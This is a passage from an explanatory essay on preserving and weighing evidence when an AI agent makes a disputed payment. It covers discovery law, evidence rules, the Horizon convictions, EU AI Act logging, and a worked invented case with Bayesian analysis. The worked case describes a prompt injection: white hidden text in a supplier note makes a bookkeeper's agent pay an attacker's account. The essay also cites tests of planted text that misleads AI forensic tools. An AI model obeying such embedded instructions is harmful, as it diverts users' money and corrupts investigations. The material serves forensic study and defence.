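A company that can reasonably expect to be a party to an American civil lawsuit also has a duty to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records. A company that is only a witness usually has no such duty until it receives a subpoena or court order. So if the bookkeeper may bring a claim against the provider, her letter should say so and not just ask for help.

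Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party loses after its duty to preserve them begins. If other sources can't replace the records, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. But the judge can tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of them. A provider whose system deleted the logs on its usual schedule would probably avoid that instruction, even if it was careless not to stop the deletion.

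The same rule applies to the bookkeeper. If she lets OpenClaw delete its logs before she sues, the provider can complain that she lost evidence.

The safest response to a conflict of interest is to get the raw records early, with hashes, instead of relying on the provider's summary, and to compare them with the bank's log and the user's local transcript. The transcript needs the same scrutiny as the provider's records. If the provider refuses to release confidential material, a court can appoint a neutral examiner or allow only the lawyers and experts to see it.

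### How courts compel and limit disclosure

The best-known dispute over AI chat records arose from copyright lawsuits by The New York Times and others against OpenAI. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September.

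Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search them itself and produce only those relevant to the publishers' works, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The decisions show that a court can override a provider's deletion policy and require it to produce more records than it selects, but chats from May 2025 won't necessarily still exist for every later dispute. A request for one agent session is much narrower, but removing the user's identity would defeat its purpose.

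The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law from 1986, generally bars the providers it covers from giving the contents of a customer's communications to a private litigant without consent, even in response to a subpoena. Police can get the contents with a warrant, and can require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they apply for one. How far the Act covers AI services is unsettled, because Congress wrote it with email and remote storage in mind. The user can often avoid this restriction by downloading the records or consenting to their release, and a judge in a civil case can order the user to do so.

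Users sometimes create new evidence by discussing a dispute with a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not privileged. Claude was not a lawyer, its terms did not promise confidentiality, and his lawyers had not told him to use it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented woman's ChatGPT materials, treating ChatGPT as a tool for preparing her case. The two rulings arose from different facts, but a user who asks her agent to help explain away a payment can't count on that conversation staying private.

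In Europe, the provider and the police are often in different countries. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU member state have been able to demand data directly from a service provider in another, according to *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (The Irish Times, 2026). The provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. These orders are only for criminal cases, so they would not help the bookkeeper in a private dispute with her bank. They also cover only certain kinds of service, including those for which storing users' data is a defining feature. An agent that keeps a long history for its users fits that description better than one that keeps nothing.

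### AI tools that read the evidence

A company may have millions of log entries, so investigators increasingly use AI to search them, as Hugging Face did after an intrusion into its systems. According to Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics*, British reforms will give prosecutors new AI tools for disclosure. But an investigator's AI tool has to read the same material as the agent under investigation, so if hidden text in an invoice hijacked the bookkeeper's agent, similar text could mislead the tool too.

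Nakajima, in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, tested whether text planted in evidence could make AI forensic assistants overlook signs of an attack. Across 800 trials with four models, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending heavily on the analyst's instructions. When the instructions required an answer in a strict format, the planted text never fooled three of the models and fooled the fourth in 12 percent of trials. With a looser request, one of those three was fooled every time.

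Strict instructions are therefore a sensible precaution but not a guarantee. Investigators should give the tool a copy of the evidence and no power to change anything, and a person should check its findings against the original entries. Where an ordinary text search is enough, it avoids this risk because it can't follow instructions. The custody record should also name the AI tool and its version and include the instructions it received, so the other side can test its work.

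### American rules for machine records

Before a federal court admits a log, the party offering it must show that the log is what the party claims it is. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion. One way to meet this requirement, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the system that made the log and show that the system "produces an accurate result".

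Since December 2017, two provisions have allowed a written certificate to replace a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, so an engineer at the provider could use it to certify the server logs. The examiner who copied the bookkeeper's disk could use Rule 902(14), which covers data copied from a device or file and usually relies on matching hashes. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to object.

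Neither certificate establishes that the contents are true. The 902(13) certificate might show that the provider's system produced the line "user approved payment", but not that the user approved anything. Someone could also certify an exact copy of a transcript that the user had edited the day before.

Hearsay, the usual objection to out-of-court statements, is less of an obstacle than it might appear. The bookkeeper's own messages are not hearsay when her opponent offers them against her. A hidden instruction in an invoice normally isn't hearsay either, because it is offered to show its effect on the agent, not to prove any fact it asserts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks hearsay law probably doesn't apply to the model's own output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI system.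 The better objection to the model's output is that it may be wrong.

The Committee has tried to address that problem with a new Rule 707. It would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. A log entry recording a payment would usually fall outside the rule because it contains no expert opinion. An AI tool's conclusion that "the hidden text caused the payment" would probably fall within it.

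The proposal has stalled. Public comment closed in February 2026, and many people objected that its original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad. In May the Committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it yet. Except in unusual cases, the new version would require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced its answer. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

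Rule 707 is also missing from the amendments published for comment in August, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026). Those amendments include a change to Rule 902, but it concerns the public records of Native American tribes. The Committee scheduled a symposium on Rule 707 for October, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Even before the summer, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

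The Committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for evidence that someone may have faked with generative AI. A person who challenged a transcript as an AI fake would first need some evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets. The Committee sees no need for the rule yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported having dealt with the issue. For now, the jury will usually decide whether to believe a bare claim that the transcript is fake.

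### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

English courts start from a more trusting position. They treat computers as mechanical instruments, and the lawyer David Allen Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes the traditional presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and the presumption replaced it. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, writes that no presumption replaced the equivalent provision for civil cases.

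The Post Office prosecutions showed the danger of assuming that entries recorded under a person's account came from that person. From 1999 to 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local branches, of theft, fraud or false accounting based on data from an accounting system called Horizon. The data showed money missing from their branches. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed many of the convictions by statute in 2024.

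Sources disagree about how much the presumption contributed. *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* argues that the Post Office relied on it to win these cases. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* replies that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. Both may be right, because prosecutors don't need to cite a presumption that the defence can't find evidence to challenge. The Post Office also failed to disclose known faults, which a new presumption alone would not have fixed.

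In principle, a defendant needs little evidence to rebut the presumption. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the prosecution must then prove the system's reliability to the criminal standard. But whoever runs the system usually holds the evidence of a fault. The bookkeeper would have the same difficulty finding evidence of a fault in a provider's server, though she might be able to start with her own transcript.

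The presumption should also be limited when applied to an agent. It may support a finding that the bank's computer correctly recorded a payment at 10:42, but it should not support a finding that the model understood the request, because a language model can pick the wrong supplier while every machine involved is working correctly.

The government asked for views on reform in January 2025. In March 2026, peers debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption and let courts require proof of reliability. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the minister believing that she would address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Baroness Chakrabarti then withdrew the amendment, leaving the presumption in place.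 Arbuthnot also asked for changes to the civil rules. Because ministers can pursue this reform through court rules without a new Act, lawyers need to check the current rules before relying on the presumption.

Arbuthnot pointed out that other countries manage without trusting computers so much. He cited a letter in which the minister wrote that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He noted that their criminal courts had not "ground to a halt".

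### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these are systems for listed uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires them to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

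Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. This helps protect against the silent updates that worry Dehghantanha and Homayoun, although the Act does not require a verifiable link between an action and a model version.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

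The Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply to most personal agents. Paying invoices and answering email are not among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and it places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A bookkeeper who uses an agent at work is a professional user, but that doesn't make the agent high-risk. If her company started using the same agent to rank job applicants, that change of purpose could give the company the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

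How long an ordinary invoice agent's logs last depends on the software's default settings, the provider's policy and what the user saved.

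## A worked investigation of one disputed transfer

Suppose the bookkeeper reports the missing $4,800 on the same day, and an examiner copies her laptop before anyone restarts OpenClaw. This case and its numbers are invented. The examiner first establishes what happened and whether anything other than the agent could have done it. The examiner then traces the payee's account number, compares the payment with the request, and runs the agent again.

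### The payment at 10:42

The bank's log contains a $4,800 transfer at 10:42 to an account ending in 7731, which the company had never paid before. The transcript contains a payment call for the same amount and account at 10:40. The laptop's clock runs two minutes slow, which explains the gap. The bank's payment reference links the two records better, because it appears in both the log and the tool result.

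A stolen login is also unlikely, because a thief paying from another machine would not have left the reference in the agent's transcript. Someone else could have typed the request at the bookkeeper's desk, but she says she typed it herself at 10:30. The transcript and the linked chat accounts contain no other requests from that day.

Malware is harder to exclude. The examiner finds one adware program and runs it on an isolated machine, where it only opens advertising windows. BCS's *It was the big wooden horse your honour* warns that such a test can't cover every trigger, since some malware waits for a particular application to start. The examiner therefore repeats the test with OpenClaw and the bank's website open. Caffrey's acquittal showed that a jury may believe malware was responsible even when nobody can find it, but here the transcript and the runtime log agree on every step, so there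 is little left that malware would explain. If a 2 percent chance of malware remained, the three explanations below would share the other 98 percent.

### Where the account number came from

The bookkeeper's request was "Pay Northfield's June bill to the account on file." The examiner searches for the full number of the account that was paid, with and without spaces, in everything the agent had received before the payment. The number isn't in the bookkeeper's messages, the agent's memory or any older invoice. It first appears at 10:33, when the agent opened a delivery note sent from an email address that differs from Northfield's by one letter. A preserved record links that tool result to the exact file.

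The note lists the account number in visible text, as an account for pallet deposits. A line of white text on the white page adds that all Northfield bills must now be paid into this account.

The bookkeeper's request justified a $4,800 payment to Northfield, but nothing she wrote supports using account 7731. The payment looks legitimate because the supplier and amount match her request, but *AttriGuard* warns that attackers can easily manipulate attribution based on plausibility. The bookkeeper had signed no delegation record that fixed the payee. She pressed "Allow" in a window that read "Pay Northfield Supplies $4,800?", but the window didn't show the account number.

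The three explanations predict different results:

| Test | User intent | Model error | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the number first appears | Usually in her own message | In material with no order to pay it | In outside material with an order to pay it |
| Fit with the request | Fits, unless she hid her wishes | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Replay without the hidden line | Still pays 7731 if she asked openly | Still pays 7731 about as often | Rarely pays 7731 |

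### Sixty replays

The examiner restores the laptop's contents on an isolated machine and connects the agent to a simulated bank so that no real money moves. Each replay starts just before the agent opened the note and uses the same model version and settings.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software for this kind of test. The software restarts an agent from a chosen step, changes one thing, lets the agent decide everything afterwards, and measures how often the harm recurs. One replay isn't enough, because a model on a provider's servers can give different outputs even at its least random setting. This happens because the number of requests the servers process together causes tiny differences in rounding. Shah could repeat runs exactly with a model on a local machine, but many agents use hosted models.

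The examiner runs three versions of the case 20 times each. The ranges are 95 percent Wilson intervals, which Shah uses to show how uncertain a rate is after a small number of runs.

| Delivery note | Runs that paid 7731 | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| Hidden line removed, number kept | 1 of 20 | 1–24% |

The first two rows can't show whether the agent followed the hidden line or only confused pallet deposits with bills. Removing the note took away the agent's only source for the number, so it could not have paid 7731 in either case. The third version separates the two explanations because it kept the number but removed the order to pay it. The payments almost stopped, so the hidden line probably redirected the agent. *CausalArmor* (2026) calls this kind of removal test leave-one-out.

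The step from which the examiner restarts the agent also affects the result. If the examiner restarted from the first step, the agent might search the mailbox differently and never open the note. A harmless early step could then seem to matter, because rerunning it also reruns every later choice. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh choice still significantly changes the outcome. Shah checked the method on small artificial systems with known causes, so it still needs testing on real disputes.

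### Earlier attempts to put numbers on the malware defence

Researchers have been trying since at least 2008 to express the strength of digital evidence as a probability. *Reasoning about Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Kwan, Chow and colleagues, 2008) analysed a Hong Kong case in which a man had shared a pirated film through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. It used a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked claims and evidence with a probability for each link. The main claim was that the seized computer was the film's original source. Five steps, such as copying the film from a disc, supported that claim, and eighteen possible traces supported the steps. The researchers asked 31 police and customs staff how often such traces appear.

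The network started with equal probabilities for "yes", "no" and "uncertain". With every trace present, it gave the main claim a probability of 92.54 percent. Removing two traces that press reports suggested were missing lowered the probability only to 92.27 percent.

This stability offers little reassurance, because two assumed figures largely determined the result. Kwan and colleagues assumed that each of the five steps had a 60 percent chance of being true if the computer was the source, and a 35 percent chance if it wasn't. Perfect proof of all five steps would therefore favour the claim that the computer was the source by (0.6 ÷ 0.35)⁵, or about 14.8 to 1, which is 94 percent. Kwan and colleagues wrote that the result confirmed the guilty verdict, but the claim didn't address who had used the computer.

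Overill, Silomon and Chow, in *A Complexity Based Model for Quantifying Forensic Evidential Probabilities*, compared the same prosecution case with a hypothetical malware defence, in which a Trojan brought the film, shared it and removed itself. They assumed that the probability of a process is inversely proportional to the number of operations it needs. The user's route needed about 4.3 billion operations and the Trojan's about 19.8 billion, so the odds were 4.6 to 1 against the Trojan, which gives the prosecution's account a probability of 82 percent.

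Nearly all of that difference came from the size of the film. The model counted the film's data once on the user's route and 4.6 times on the Trojan's route, which included unpacking and deleting the film. When the researchers gave more weight to the user's clicks and typing, the odds fell to 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68 percent. An up-to-date malware scanner reduced the Trojan's probability from 18 to 0.36 percent, but this assumed that scanners catch 98 percent of Trojans, a figure from the companies that sell the scanners.

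The central assumption is also doubtful. Once someone has written a Trojan, running a billion extra operations takes almost no extra effort. The model would work even worse for agents, because an agent needs far more computation than a person to make an ordinary payment.

Later figures varied widely. *Quantitative evaluation of the results of digital forensic investigations* (Overill and Collie, 2021) reports complexity-based odds against a Trojan of 2.979 to 1 for one small picture, or 197.9 to 1 with a scanner running. For five common cybercrimes in Hong Kong, the odds were between 100 and 1,000 to 1. In *Evaluation of Evidence in Internet Auction Fraud Investigations*, by Kwan, Overill and colleagues, the evidence favoured the prosecution's explanation by a factor of 164,000, according to the review. The underlying probabilities came from customs investigators who had worked on the prosecutions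 and so were not neutral judges of the defence's explanation.

Vink (2025), in *Follow the trace*, built a more detailed network for an invented case in which a man says that someone used remote access to put illegal files on his computer. The findings were 1,428 times more probable if he had downloaded the files himself than if someone else had put them there, although a figure caption gives 1,190. One estimate Vink had to make was how likely a stranger would be to put the files in the man's home folder. Vink chose 50 percent because the stranger's motive was unknown. A computer examiner has no special knowledge of such motives, and Vink advises telling the court when a result depends on estimates outside the expert's field.

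### Combining the findings

A likelihood ratio compares how probable a finding would be under two explanations. If E is the evidence and H₁ and H₂ are the explanations, then

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂).

The first fraction on the right is the odds before considering this evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. Their product is the odds after considering it.

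The examiner's invented estimates for the $4,800 payment are:

| Finding | User intent | Model error | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| She named the account on file and never mentioned 7731 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7731 first appears in an email with a hidden order to pay it | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| The replays depend on the hidden line | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.006 | 0.00045 | 0.432 |

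A user who wanted the payment would usually have to tell the agent to make it, hence the 0.2. If the cause was model error, a hidden order to pay the same account would be a remarkable coincidence, hence the 0.01. The 0.05 is for the possibility that the user planted the order herself.

The likelihood ratio for injection over error is 0.432 ÷ 0.00045 = 960. For injection over intent it is 0.432 ÷ 0.006 = 72. The replays don't affect the second ratio, because a hidden line works equally well whoever wrote it. Even 20,000 replays would not show whether she wrote it.

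The next table applies these products to different starting probabilities. In each cell, the figures are for intent, error and injection.

| Starting probabilities | After the evidence |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.4%, 0.1%, 98.5% |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 1.3%, 1.8%, 96.8% |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 20.0%, 0.1%, 79.9% |
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 57.6%, under 0.1%, 42.3% |

Model error becomes unlikely whatever the starting odds, but whether intent or injection is more likely depends on how suspicious of the bookkeeper one was initially. A bank that sees many dishonest claims might start near the bottom row, and her employer near the top. Vink notes that starting odds typically lie outside a digital examiner's expertise. They can't be derived from published incidents either.

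The result depends as much on the estimates as on the starting odds. Nobody has measured how often dishonest users plant hidden orders. If the examiner raised the estimate of that rate from 0.05 to 0.2, the ratio of 72 would fall to 18. With a starting probability of 90 percent for intent, the two explanations would then be equally likely.

### When two findings are really one

Suppose the examiner finds the hidden line in the mailbox, in the agent's download folder and in the transcript. The line is 80 times as likely to be found if the cause was injection as if it was error (0.8 ÷ 0.01). The copies in the folder and transcript add almost no further evidence, because the agent made them when it opened the email, so multiplying three such ratios to get 512,000 would greatly overstate the case for injection.

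The correct rule for two findings is

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H).

The second probability must be conditional on the first finding. The replay estimates above are, since they were calculated given that the note contains the hidden line.

Overill and Collie suggest that items of digital evidence can often count as independent "to a first approximation". Kwan and colleagues are more cautious and cite researchers who insist on modelling the connections between items. This caution is justified, because a single visit to a website can leave a history entry, a cookie and a cached page. A network can link all three traces to that visit, which avoids counting them as independent evidence of it.

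### Objections in court

English judges have been wary of such calculations. In *R v T* (2010), a murder case, an expert used likelihood ratios to reach the opinion that there was "moderate" support for the view that the defendant's trainers had made marks at the scene. The Open University explains that damage visible in the marks didn't match the trainers, which should have counted in the defendant's favour, but the expert treated it as neutral. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction.

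The court also objected that nobody had disclosed or debated the method at trial, calling this "contrary to principles of open justice" (quoted in StatsChat, 2011). According to Slaw's *Probability, Nike Trainers, and Murder*, the court said likelihood ratios should not be used outside DNA evidence and possibly other fields with "a firm statistical base".

*The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* argues that the judges misunderstood the method, which is a way of reasoning and doesn't itself require a database. That is correct, but it doesn't make an invented 0.05 any more reliable. The replay rates at least come from an experiment that the other side can repeat. In *R v Dlugosz* (2013), the Court of Appeal held that an expert may give an opinion without reliable statistics if the opinion has another sufficiently reliable basis (judgment published by The National Archives).

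An examiner in England would therefore do better to explain the findings in words and disclose any calculations behind them. Vink similarly recommends keeping the network in the case file and telling the court that it exists. Jurors may also misread a ratio of 72 as meaning that injection is 72 times more likely than intent, which would be true only if the two had started out equally likely.

### If the bookkeeper planted the note

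Now suppose the examiner finds a draft of the delivery note on the bookkeeper's laptop, saved the evening before the payment. The draft doesn't change the findings about the time, the account number's origin or the replay results. The hidden line still caused the payment, but if she put it there for that purpose, the explanation is user intent.

If the chance of finding such a draft is 0.3 under intent and 0.001 under injection, its likelihood ratio is 300 in favour of intent. With equal starting odds, the earlier evidence favoured injection by 72 to 1, so the new odds are 300 ÷ 72, or about 4.2 to 1 for intent, which makes the probability of intent about 81 percent.

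The examiner then learns that account 7731 belongs to the user's cousin. This makes the user look worse, but it isn't independent evidence if the cousin sometimes uses her laptop, since he could have written the draft note there and put in his own account number. The examiner had set aside the possibility that someone else used the laptop, and now has to reconsider it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the unpredictability of AI systems can give people plausible deniability. That unpredictability also makes a fake attack harder to plan. The hidden line failed in 6 of the 20 replays, so a careful planner would probably have tested it first. Old transcripts, deleted conversations and small earlier transfers might show any tests. Finding none would be weak evidence in her favour, because she could have tested the line on another computer.

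### If the transcript is missing

In another version, there is no draft, and the transcript and runtime log are gone. The bank can still prove the transfer, and the mailbox still contains a note with a hidden instruction to pay the account that received the money. But the examiner can't show what the bookkeeper asked for or whether the agent opened the note.

An exact replay is also impossible, because the examiner would have to guess the request and the rest of the context. Tests with a made-up request could show that the note can redirect such an agent, but not that it did so that day.

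Only the second row of the estimates remains. Even if its figures stay the same, the ratio for injection over intent falls from 72 to 16, and the ratio for injection over error falls from 960 to 80. With equal starting odds, injection is still 93 percent likely. If the starting probability of intent is 90 percent, however, intent is slightly more likely than injection, at 53 percent to 47.

The missing transcript also reopens the question of whether the agent made the payment at all. The bookkeeper might have read the visible account number and typed it into the bank's website herself. The provider's server records could settle this if they still exist.

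### From the likeliest cause to a state of mind

The transcript was intact and the laptop held no draft, so prompt injection was the most likely cause unless the investigator had very strongly suspected the bookkeeper from the start. That finding would support her claim that she didn't intend the payment, but it wouldn't clear her of recklessness if hidden text had misdirected her agent before and she had left it running with the same access.

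The draft on her laptop raised the probability of intent to 81 percent, which is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Proving that she wrote the hidden line would not prove that she meant to steal. She might have been testing whether her agent would act on it, using her cousin's account to keep the money safe, and then forgotten to delete the note.

The two stories differ mainly in what she would do next. If her test had gone wrong, she would recognise the account and could ask her cousin to return the money. If she told the bank that she had never seen the account and asked for a refund, that claim would be better evidence of her intentions than all sixty replays.
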